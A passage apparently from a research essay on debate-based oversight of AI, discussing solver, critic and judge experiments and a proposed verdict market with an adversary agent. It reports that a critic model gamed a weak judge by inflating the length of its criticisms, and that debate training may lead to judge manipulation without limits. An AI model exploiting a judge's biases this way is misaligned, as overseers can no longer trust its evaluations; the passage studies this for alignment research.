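It matters more that accuracy lasted than that it peaked higher. On questions without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop.

An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this. Elasky and colleagues found that such replies made no measurable difference, but they didn't train their models, so their debaters had no chance to learn to exploit a judge.

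The experiment is encouraging for a verdict market, because the critic did the job that later copies of Adv would have to do. Still, Adv's task is harder in some ways. The critic earned more whenever the judge rejected a solution, while Adv is rewarded for moving M in either direction. The critic and the solver also had the same information, and a judge can check the individual steps of a mathematical solution.

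The critic could fool the judge too. In early trials its criticisms grew steadily longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by penalising criticisms that went over a limit of 50 to 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead to judge manipulation unless developers add restrictions like this. Developers could limit Adv's arguments in the same way, but a short limit would also prevent Adv from making corrections that take longer to explain.
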